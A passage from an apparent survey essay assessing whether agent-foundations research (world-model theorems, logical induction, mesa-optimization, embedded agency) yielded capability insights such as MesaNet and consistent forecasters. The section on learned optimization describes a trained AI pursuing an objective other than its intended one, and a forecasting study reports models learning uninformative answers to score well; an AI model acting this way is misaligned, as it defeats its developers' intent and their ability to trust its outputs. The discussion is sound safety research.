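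Suppose the agent is a robot and a sticking door opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure can estimate it by having the robot press a red or blue button before pushing the door 100 times. The robot succeeds with red if the door opens at most r times, and with blue if it opens more than r times. When r is 29, blue is better because the door has a 54% chance of opening more than 29 times. When r is 30, red is better because the door has a 55% chance of opening at most 30 times. The observer raises r one step at a time, sees an ideal robot switch from blue to red at 30, and estimates the probability as 29.5/100. The observer only needs to see which button the robot chooses, so the robot never has to push the door and its internal workings can stay hidden.

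A less competent robot might switch too early or too late. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The test with 100 pushes involves 201 sub-goals, two for each push and one for the button. If the robot's success rate is at least 90% of the best possible, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.05. With 400 pushes, the maximum error falls to 0.024. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the test with 100 pushes could be off by 0.003, three times the true probability, so a competent agent may know little about unlikely events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

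They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and gave them goals of various lengths. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shortest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and long goals. Most of the improvement came from more experience, since agents trained on 500 steps still had an error of 0.155 on the longest goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

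However, each of these agents was designed to learn an explicit model from its random steps and use it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour when the agent is known to have one. Testing an agent without a built-in model would have been more informative, since the theorem is most surprising for such agents.

The word "contain" in the paper's title means only that the agent's policy, its complete set of responses to every situation and goal, determines the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, so the theorem doesn't establish mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimization process.

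### How competent the agent has to be

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state of the world. Agents therefore can't avoid learning about their environment by randomizing, although an observer gets a less accurate model from a randomizing agent. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternative sequences, which is far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

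*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) presents its results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. Nayebi assumes only that the agent does well on average, a more realistic condition for trained systems that handle most tasks but fail badly at a few. He also proves that good average performance requires a memory that distinguishes histories which lead to the same current observation but call for different bets. Suppose the agent should bet confidently on rain after one such history and against rain after another. If it remembers the two identically, it must do badly after at least one of them.

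An agent that makes a simple bet on rain shows only that it considers rain more likely than not. To find out whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%, an observer has to offer it a series of choices between rain and lotteries with known odds. Nayebi stresses that an agent can perform well without making distinctions that its tasks don't test. His main text includes no experiments.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises the more serious difficulty that, if an agent isn't reliably competent across the whole set of goals, an observer who sees only its policy can't rule out a false world in which that policy would perform acceptably. The paper argues that general agents tend to be near-optimal only at certain critical steps, and it offers guarantees for those steps instead of for the whole model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise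 finds that an agent optimal for a single reward has only partial information about its world. Today's AI agents complete some long tasks and fail at others of similar length, so it is safer to infer that they have learned pieces of a world model.

### Whether different networks converge

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so researchers can measure which inputs it places close together. The paper surveys earlier findings of convergence and shows that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar. It proposes that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes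 a translator between the representations of different text models, trained without any matching pairs.

Later tests have given mixed results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that using larger models and combining comparisons across many layers can both inflate similarity scores. When Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the scores for chance agreement, the upward trend in measures of overall similarity mostly disappeared. Larger models still agreed more often on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

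Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when applied to the best match among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. Philosophers have also raised objections, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. There is therefore good evidence that models agree about neighbours, but it remains a hypothesis that they share a single model of reality.

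This research probably arose independently of natural abstractions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces it to work on "convergent learning" from 2015, about five years before Wentworth began his agenda. The *Natural abstractions* page of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among the agenda's outputs, but the list groups papers by subject and doesn't show where their ideas came from. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that convergence is common, so there the theorists were drawing on the experiments. The theory may also have had some informal influence on the experiments.

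The experiments don't confirm the theorems either, because nobody in this debate has checked whether the shared representations satisfy mediation and redundancy. Nayebi proves that if two agents do well on the same tasks and their memories contain no distinctions beyond those the tasks require, the memories must be the same up to relabelling. But a relabelling can change which memories are close together, so the theorem doesn't imply that networks will represent the same items as neighbours. Large networks also probably store a lot that their tasks don't require.

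### Advice for builders or an explanation of what they built

Many AI developers prefer model-free training, in which an agent learns what to do without an explicit model of the consequences, partly because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn. Richens and colleagues think this difficulty is no longer a good reason to avoid explicit models if, as their theorem implies, every general agent has to learn a world model anyway. Explicit models can make planning easier and reduce the amount of data an agent needs.

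But the same theorem can justify leaving a world model out of an agent's design, since a model-free agent that becomes good at long tasks will have learned one anyway. The theorem applies to every architecture that reaches a given level of competence, so it can't show which one gets there with the least computation, which is what a builder needs to know. Sutton's bitter lesson would favour whichever method makes better use of growing computing power. Builders also had explicit world models long before the theorem. Richens and colleagues cite a 2018 paper called *World Models* and a 2020 system that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

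The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of why an agent trained on a limited set of tasks might be able to do others. If the agent has to learn how its world works to do the training tasks, that knowledge is also useful elsewhere. As future work, Richens and colleagues suggest finding small sets of simple tasks that an agent can master only by learning a complete world model, and training agents on them. If these agents outperformed agents trained on an ordinary mixture of tasks with the same computing budget, the theorem would have led to a capability insight.

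Natural latents earn no grade of uptake, because Wentworth and Lorell built no system with them and the experiments on convergence have a separate origin. The 2025 theorem on general agents earns at most grade 1. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which is about designing such agents, mentions a model implicit in a policy as only one of many meanings of "world model". The procedure for extracting that model is a real design, but it helps people inspect an agent, not make it more capable. Richens and Everitt's method earns a generous grade 2 as a new way to discover causes, though it requires an agent that can already cope with every change, and its baseline of random guessing is too weak for grade 3. Even this grade counts for agent foundations only if the field is defined broadly, since the method came from an industrial laboratory whose researchers cited Wentworth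 for his criticism of an older theorem.

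## Experiments on making forecasters consistent

The closest thing to a practical test of logical induction is a series of experiments on language models that make forecasts. Given a question, such as whether a candidate will win an election, the model outputs a probability. It usually answers each question separately, so its probabilities for related questions often contradict each other, and a trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting on several of them at once. Logical induction rules out unlimited profits of this kind. The experiments test whether removing the contradictions makes forecasts more accurate.

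### What a contradiction is worth

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks for judging forecasters without waiting years to learn what happened. The checks follow from the laws of probability. The forecasts for a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. The other seven checks involve "and", "or" and conditional probabilities.

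The arbitrage metric treats the forecasts as prices posted by a market maker, who adjusts each price as people trade. Someone who moves the price of a claim from a to b earns ln(b/a) dollars if the claim turns out true and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it turns out false. A negative result is a loss. The metric is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.6 as well. The arbitrageur moves both prices to 0.5. If the claim is true, this loses 0.182 dollars on the claim and earns 0.223 on the denial, and if the claim is false, the two amounts change places. The profit is about 4 cents either way. In general, if the forecasts are a for the claim and b for its denial, the profit is

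−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 yield a profit of about 0.01, so halving the excess over 100% cuts the profit to a quarter. Contradictions of the same size yield more profit near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 100% by ten points, but yield 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

The experiments used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each check. Even o1-mini, one of the reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the groups drawn from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

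### Consistency as a sign of skill

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters that contradicted themselves less usually had better Brier scores. The link was strongest for the conditional probability check, which requires the chance of two events together to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions, but at 0.71 on questions the team generated from news articles. None of the other 39 reported correlations was above 0.9. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

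Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Errors on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, predicted forecasting accuracy slightly less well, at 0.55 and 0.38. These figures come from no more than 14 forecasters, several of which share an underlying model, so they suggest a tendency at best.

### Trading the contradictions away

If contradictions tend to accompany errors, removing the contradictions might also remove some errors. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses the small model GPT-4o-mini. To answer a question, the program generates related questions, asks the model about each, and returns the probability to which an arbitrageur would move the original forecast.

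One round does not remove every contradiction. Suppose three wordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Arbitrage between the first two moves the first to about 0.55, but arbitrage between the last two moves the second to about 0.65, so the first two forecasts still differ. The team therefore applied the program to its own output for up to four rounds. Doing this with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they used only a few checks. The table shows their results on the news questions after four rounds.

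| Check used for arbitrage | Average violation of that check | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Arbitrage on negation nearly eliminated contradictions between forecasts for a claim and its negation, but violations of the conditional probability rule doubled and accuracy got worse. Paleka and colleagues conclude that arbitrage did not reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on the checks left out of the arbitrage.

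The last row is more encouraging than that conclusion. The expected evidence check requires the probability of an event to equal a weighted average of its probabilities if another event happens and if it doesn't. Arbitrage on this check reduced the average violation of all ten checks and improved the Brier score by about 6%. But it used 13 forecasts per question, while the plain model used one, and combining several forecasts is often more accurate than using one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later improved a different forecaster's Brier score by 6.6% just by combining ten runs on the same question. The gain from paraphrasing has a similar explanation, because arbitrage between two wordings amounts to averaging their forecasts on a logarithmic scale.

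### Why a sign of skill may not be a way to improve it

Better information about the world probably makes a model's forecasts both more accurate and more consistent, which would produce the correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy. A forecaster with no information about the world can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

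However, a theorem supports removing contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older result to show that moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones reduces their total squared error whatever the outcome. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its denial 0.4, the nearest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. The total squared error then falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if the claim is true, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false.

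The guarantee applies only to the total. When the claim is true, the squared error on the original question, which is the one a user asked, rises from 0.04 to 0.09. If a model handles negated questions worse than plain ones, arbitrage will tend to pull a good forecast toward a worse one. This may be why arbitrage on negation hurt accuracy.

Consistency checks also catch only some of the mistakes that a logical inductor has to correct. For example, the market that charged 15 cents for claims about the digits of pi would pass the negation check every time if it charged 85 cents for their denials. Traders correct that mispricing by learning from settled bets, but ArbitrageForecaster never learns from outcomes.

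Paleka and colleagues also did not present ArbitrageForecaster as a test of logical induction. They credit Robin Hanson's work on market makers and the Dutch book tradition that Ramsey and de Finetti began, and their references don't include logical induction. Pallavi Sudhir knew about it, having analysed it with Tran-Thanh ten months earlier, so it may have influenced the work without being cited. The experiment tests a principle that ArbitrageForecaster shares with logical induction, but it doesn't test the inductor itself.

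### Training models to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues suggested training models to minimize the arbitrage metric, but warned that a model might learn to score well without forecasting any better. Dragonevskiy encountered this problem when training small language models against a trader that looks for guaranteed profits, an idea the paper attributes partly to logical induction. The training cut the profit available from inconsistent forecasts on a statement and its negation by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers.

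Adding another training term, which rewarded calibration, prevented the collapse. Accuracy on other tasks didn't fall, but Dragonevskiy doesn't claim that it improved. A control run without the trader showed that the trader made answers agree across question formats. In a model with 7 billion parameters, however, contradictions almost disappeared while the model became nearly certain about most items, so some of its consistency was overconfidence.

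Dragonevskiy also argues that scale alone won't eliminate contradictions. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and write formally 80% of the time, while the other half deny it and write formally 20% of the time. A model that predicts their text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is casual. A trader could then buy a bet on the claim at 20 cents and sell it at 80. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already imitates the writers correctly.

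This argument applies to models trained only to predict text. Developers can also reward a model for accurate forecasts, which has a better record. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with rewards based on several scoring rules all had better Brier scores than the original model on 965 new questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that training on outcomes can reduce arbitrage violations even when nobody targets them. The effect varies by consistency check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning cut one model's violations of the "and" rule by 75% but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46%. Most of this fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since a general learning method improved accuracy and also improved consistency somewhat.

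The best evidence that consistency can add an extra benefit comes from Yuan and colleagues, at MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater. They used GPT-5.1 with web search to produce forecasts and written reasoning for groups of related questions. They then trained a smaller model to read each group and revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, penalized contradictions and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts. On questions published after the smaller model's release, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

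Perfect consistency was easier to achieve but less useful. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, and the reasoning helps the model identify which one. ArbitrageForecaster uses only the numbers, so its output is a compromise between a well-supported forecast and a careless one.

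The trained model beat the combination of ten runs by less than three percentage points on accuracy but by much more on consistency. Unlike the ten runs, it had also learned from past outcomes, so its lead doesn't measure the value of consistency alone.

### A market inside the learner

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, a reinforcement learning agent made of many small programs that trade with each other. At each step, the programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. If one program can turn a half-finished task into a reward of 10, it can afford to bid 9. The program that did the first half of the task can therefore earn 9 without collecting the reward itself.

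The idea is much older than agent foundations. In John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, simple rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the bidders set their own bids and kept the total credit fixed. In 1999, Eric Baum's Hayek machine added strict property rights, so a program had to buy control from its current owner. In 2001, Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, helped extend the machine to worlds the agent can't fully observe.

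Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add a version in which the programs trade separate parts of the world, called goods, so no program has to price everything. They prove that a market can carry out the same calculation as a simple neural network. They also develop John Wentworth's observation linking market prices to backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. They report no benchmark results.

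Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's design faces the same obstacles as logical induction. It brings in programs one by one from an endless list, which they admit is less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates the direction in which to adjust each weight. The version with several goods also needs equilibrium prices, which are often intractable to compute, and they assume that some method will find them. Market-based learners, like logical induction, need little built-in knowledge, but neural networks probably overtook them because backpropagation uses computation more efficiently. A market of language models that bid to add the next step to a chain of reasoning might avoid the endless list, but they only sketch this idea.

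Dragonevskiy's training method brings logical induction to grade 2. It uses a trader because of logical induction, and it improves consistency but not accuracy. The market architecture gets a generous grade 2, since it cites logical induction and admits programs in much the same way, though most of its design comes from Holland and Baum. ArbitrageForecaster is also a grade 2 design, but its documented sources are Hanson and the Dutch book arguments. Yuan and colleagues' system reaches grade 3 because it beats several reasonable baselines. But the rules it enforces are ordinary laws of probability, so its success does not clearly count as a capability insight from agent foundations.

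## From learned optimizers to a new language-model layer

Credit is also in dispute for the mesa-layer, a language-model component named after an idea from AI safety. The layer has produced measured gains. The idea behind the name came from researchers close to agent foundations, but most of the mathematics came from elsewhere.

### An optimizer that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

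Training a neural network is a search for weights that give a low error. Most of the networks it finds probably don't search for anything themselves, but it might find one that does, such as a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced human brains, which pursue goals of their own. Those goals can conflict with passing on genes, as when a person decides not to have children.

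Hubinger and colleagues worried that programmers might unintentionally create a powerful optimizer whose objective differed from the one they trained it on. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

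MIRI supported the research behind *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. One of the five co-authors was Scott Garrabrant, who helped invent logical induction, though the AI Alignment Forum version lists only the other four as equal contributors. The paper consists of definitions and arguments about safety, so it belongs to agent foundations more by its purpose and funding than by its method. Neural networks had already learned optimization algorithms in earlier experiments, which the paper cites.

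### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Four years later, a team at Google and ETH Zürich applied the term to transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It can get better at a task within a single text, such as after a few worked examples, even though its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning, and researchers did not fully understand where it came from.

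*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that training a transformer to predict the next token gives it a second learning algorithm. As the transformer reads, it fits a small temporary model to what it has read so far and uses that model to make its prediction. It fits the model by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that reduces its error.

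An example with single numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the transformer has read the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and must predict the number paired with 3. The second number is always double the first, so the answer is 6. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different tokens. In attention terminology, the first number in each pair is a key, the second is a value, and the 3 is a query. Linear attention, a simplified version, multiplies each value by its key, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the query. The sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so linear attention returns 30.

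This answer is badly wrong, but a learner that takes too large a step would give the same one. Suppose the learner assumes each value is w times its key, starts with w = 0, and measures its error as half the sum of its squared mistakes. The slope of the error at w = 0 is −10, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves w to 10, and the learner predicts 30. With a step size of 0.2, it would have reached w = 2 and predicted 6.

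Von Oswald and colleagues proved a general version of this. One layer of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent on the sequence so far, provided each token also contains a copy of the previous token. With suitable inputs, a stack of such layers can approximate the model that minimizes the error, and the approximation improves with more layers.

The proof shows that a transformer could work this way, so the team tested whether trained transformers do. They used artificial sequences of observations from systems in which each state determines the next. Some systems were linear, some were nonlinear, and some hid part of their state. The theory predicted that early layers would copy each observation into the token after it. After training, a linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. When the system hid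 part of its state, so that one earlier observation was not enough to predict the next, the readout could recover observations from further back.

This confirmed a prediction of the theory, but it is weak evidence for gradient descent in particular, because other explanations of in-context learning also involve copying the previous token. Von Oswald and colleagues also report that gradient-based learning described the trained transformers well across their artificial tasks, none of which involved language.

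Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out mathematically when training produces such an algorithm. They studied a single layer of linear attention and sequences in which the same rule turns each item into the next. If the first item comes from a suitable distribution, the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. A normal distribution centred on zero is suitable, but they proved that with a standard normal distribution the resulting algorithm still fails to predict the next item correctly.

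A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Training fixes the step size, but the right step size depends on how large the numbers in the sequence are. A step size that is right for numbers of size 1 will make the prediction for numbers of size 2 four times too large. Zheng and colleagues also prove that when the first item comes from other distributions, the trained layer generally doesn't perform ordinary gradient descent. The hypothesis is therefore well supported only for very small models and particular kinds of data.

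### How the mesa-layer finds the best fit

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers use many layers to approximate the best-fitting model. They designed the mesa-layer to calculate that model directly in a single layer, and reasoned that adding it to a transformer should improve performance if their hypothesis was right.

An earlier model, DeltaNet, comes closer to the best fit than linear attention does. It uses the delta rule, which corrects w after each pair in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1 and w starting at 0, the learner in the example predicts 0 for the first pair, misses by 2 and raises w to 0.2. It then predicts 0.4 for the second pair, misses by 3.6 and raises w by 0.1 × 3.6 × 2, to 0.92. For the query 3 it returns 2.76, which is too low because the learner has taken only two small steps.

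The mesa-layer chooses the w that minimizes the squared error on all the pairs so far, plus a small penalty for large values of w, known as a regularizer. With a regularizer of 0.1, the solution is

w = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (1² + 2² + 0.1) = 10 / 5.1 ≈ 1.96.

The layer returns 5.88 instead of 6 because of the regularizer. Dividing by the squared keys also solves the scale problem in Zheng and colleagues' setting, because larger numbers automatically lead to a smaller step.

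This example is unfair to the delta rule, which would have found w = 2 after the first pair with a step size of 1. The mesa-layer's advantage is clearer when keys are long lists of numbers that partly overlap. Correcting the answer for one key then disturbs the answers for similar keys, so the delta rule generally has to process the pairs several times. The mesa-layer solves a system of equations that accounts for all the overlaps at once.

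The 2023 version of the layer updated its solution one token at a time, so it couldn't make good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. In a model with about 400 million parameters, this made training roughly ten times slower. The layer also became numerically unstable if it gradually reduced the weight of old pairs. Without that reduction, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was about 23% worse.

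Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues redesigned the layer in *MESANET* (2025). The new layer keeps running totals of values times keys and keys times keys, which are 10 and 5 in the example. Before adding each new pair, it can shrink both totals to forget some of the past. It then adjusts the query instead of solving for w. In the example, it divides the query, 3, by 5.1 to get 0.588 and passes this to ordinary linear attention, which multiplies it by 10 and returns 5.88 as before.

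With real keys, the division becomes a system of equations. The layer solves it with the conjugate gradient method, a standard technique from 1952 that approaches the solution in steps. The part of each step that takes the most computation has the same form as linear attention, so the team could use existing fast code and process many tokens in parallel. With zero steps, the layer is linear attention with forgetting.

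### What the layer gained and what it cost

The team trained language models containing the new layer, called MesaNets, with 140 million, 440 million and about 1 billion parameters. The training data was 15 or 50 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of text. For comparison, they also trained transformers and several recurrent models, including Mamba2, xLSTM and DeltaNet. A recurrent model compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so each new token takes the same amount of computation regardless of the text's length. A transformer keeps every token available, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows.

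The models used the same data in the same order and had almost the same number of parameters. The team tuned the learning rate for each one and changed only the layer that combines information across tokens. These are good conditions for a fair comparison. The table shows the results for the largest models after 50 billion tokens.

| Model | Average perplexity (lower is better) | Long-range reasoning, % | Short-range reasoning, % | In-context recall, % | Word unscrambling, % |
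|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 14.58 | 41.6 | 50.5 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| xLSTM | 14.04 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 39.3 | 7.8 |
| DeltaNet | 14.05 | 43.9 | 51.6 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.87 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 13.79 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 13.79 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

A perplexity of 14 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. MesaNet's perplexity was about 5% lower than Mamba2's but only 0.6% lower than that of Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can forget. MesaNet also did best among these recurrent models on long-range reasoning, recall and word unscrambling. It did slightly worse than the others on short-range reasoning, but those tests are a poor measure of how well a layer uses context, since a transformer that could use only four tokens at a time scored 49.6% on them.

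How MesaNet compares with transformers depends on model size. Von Oswald and colleagues say in their introduction that MesaNet had lower perplexity on held-out SlimPajama text at all three sizes, but their detailed results show the transformer ahead at 140 million parameters, with a perplexity of 15.81 to MesaNet's 16.05. At 440 million, MesaNet was narrowly ahead, with 12.34 to the transformer's 12.40.

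Although the largest models had equal averages, MesaNet predicted better for more than the first 512 tokens of a text, and the transformer predicted better later, when there was more to remember. A transformer that used less compute and could see only the last 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 13.97 and scored 45.7% on long-range reasoning, slightly better than MesaNet. It did worse on recall, at 40.8%.

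MesaNet's greatest weakness compared with the full transformer is recall, where it trails by more than ten percentage points. Most of the gap comes from two of the six recall tests. In one of these, FDA, the answer is usually near the beginning of a text of about 2,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 71% to MesaNet's 33%. In SQuAD, another of the six, the answer is usually among the last 1,000 tokens, and the two models scored about the same. A recurrent model must select what to keep in memory before it reaches the question, whereas a transformer still has access to the earlier text.

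MesaNet also takes more computation to run, which von Oswald and colleagues consider its biggest shortcoming. The reported models took 30 conjugate gradient steps per query, and the layer's arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. When the team let the layer stop as soon as its solution was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine steps with no loss of performance. MesaNet generated text about as fast as other recurrent models despite the extra arithmetic, because chips spend much of their time on this task moving data in and out of memory.

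The comparison therefore holds the data and the number of parameters equal, but not the amount of computation. It also leaves out some of the competing models' strengths. Mamba and xLSTM have their own architectures, which improve perplexity, but von Oswald and colleagues put every layer into a standard transformer design. This isolates the effect of the layer, but it doesn't show that MesaNet would beat the best complete version of each competing model. A model with 1 billion parameters is also too small to show whether the advantage would hold in a frontier model.

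MesaNet fits Sutton's bitter lesson fairly well. The layer contains no knowledge of language, and within limits it turns extra computation into better predictions.

### The dispute over its ancestry

The best argument for crediting Hubinger and colleagues is how the layer was developed. The 2023 paper takes the term "mesa-optimization" from them, along with the distinction between an optimizer that people program and one that training produces. Von Oswald and colleagues looked inside transformers for an optimizer produced by training, concluded that it was approximately minimizing squared error, and designed a layer that does so exactly. They also presented the layer as a further test of the mesa-optimization hypothesis. If the safety paper led them to ask what a trained network might be optimizing, it contributed to the design.

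But the team could have reached that question without a theory of mesa-optimizers. They had already shown that transformers trained specifically to learn from examples can solve linear regression problems by gradient descent, and that work drew on older research on networks that learn how to learn. Their 2023 hypothesis extended the result to transformers trained only to predict the next token.

The mathematics is much older, and Hubinger and colleagues supplied none of it. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote about least squares in 1821, and Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the delta rule in 1960. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described "fast weights", temporary weights that a network changes as it reads, which von Oswald and colleagues name as perhaps the closest relative of their layer. The 2023 version of the layer used recursive least squares, a standard way to update a solution when new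 data arrives.

Other researchers arrived at similar layers. Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki published the "intention layer" in May 2023, four months before the mesa-layer, as part of a study of alternatives to attention. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that its formula is the same as theirs, except that the intention layer doesn't process tokens in order. Atlas, a model from 2025, uses a related layer, developed independently, that fits a model to a sliding window of recent tokens. Someone would therefore probably have built a least-squares layer for language models at around the same time without Hubinger and colleagues' paper.

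The mesa-layer isn't a mesa-optimizer in the original sense, because people programmed its optimizer. Training determines the keys and values, and therefore which problem the optimizer solves, but not how it solves it. Its objective is also just to fit the text so far, whereas the worry was about a network that makes plans to reach a goal its programmers never chose.

MesaNet gets grade 3 because it outperformed carefully tuned recurrent models with the same data and almost the same number of parameters, although it needed more computation. Mesa-optimization, the contribution from alignment research, gets only grade 1. The people who built MesaNet clearly knew its vocabulary, but they reached the hypothesis by their own route, and Garnelo and Czarnecki had already published nearly the same formula.

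## Experiments with agents that model themselves and one another

Researchers at Google have built more directly on agent foundations than the inventors of the mesa-layer did. In November 2025 they published a theory of agents that predict their own behaviour. The theory relies on theorems from alignment-motivated research. Three months later, several of them trained small neural networks with a method loosely based on the theory.

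### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant explain embedded agency with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, so she can't hold all of it in her head, and her choice is another fact about that world. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is a good model of Alexei, but nobody has an equally good model of Emmy.

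Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping problems. Three continue MIRI's 2014 agenda: decision theory, embedded world-models (which include logical uncertainty) and robust delegation (trusting a smarter successor or an improved version of oneself). The fourth, subsystem alignment, is how to keep an agent's own parts from working against it. For example, if an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subsystem to raise money, the subsystem may destroy the world to make more money.

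### Why players who predict each other get stuck

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The main guarantees that it will learn the truth require the true hypothesis to be on the list. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player in a repeated game starts with the other players' true strategies on its list, a condition known as a "grain of truth", their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

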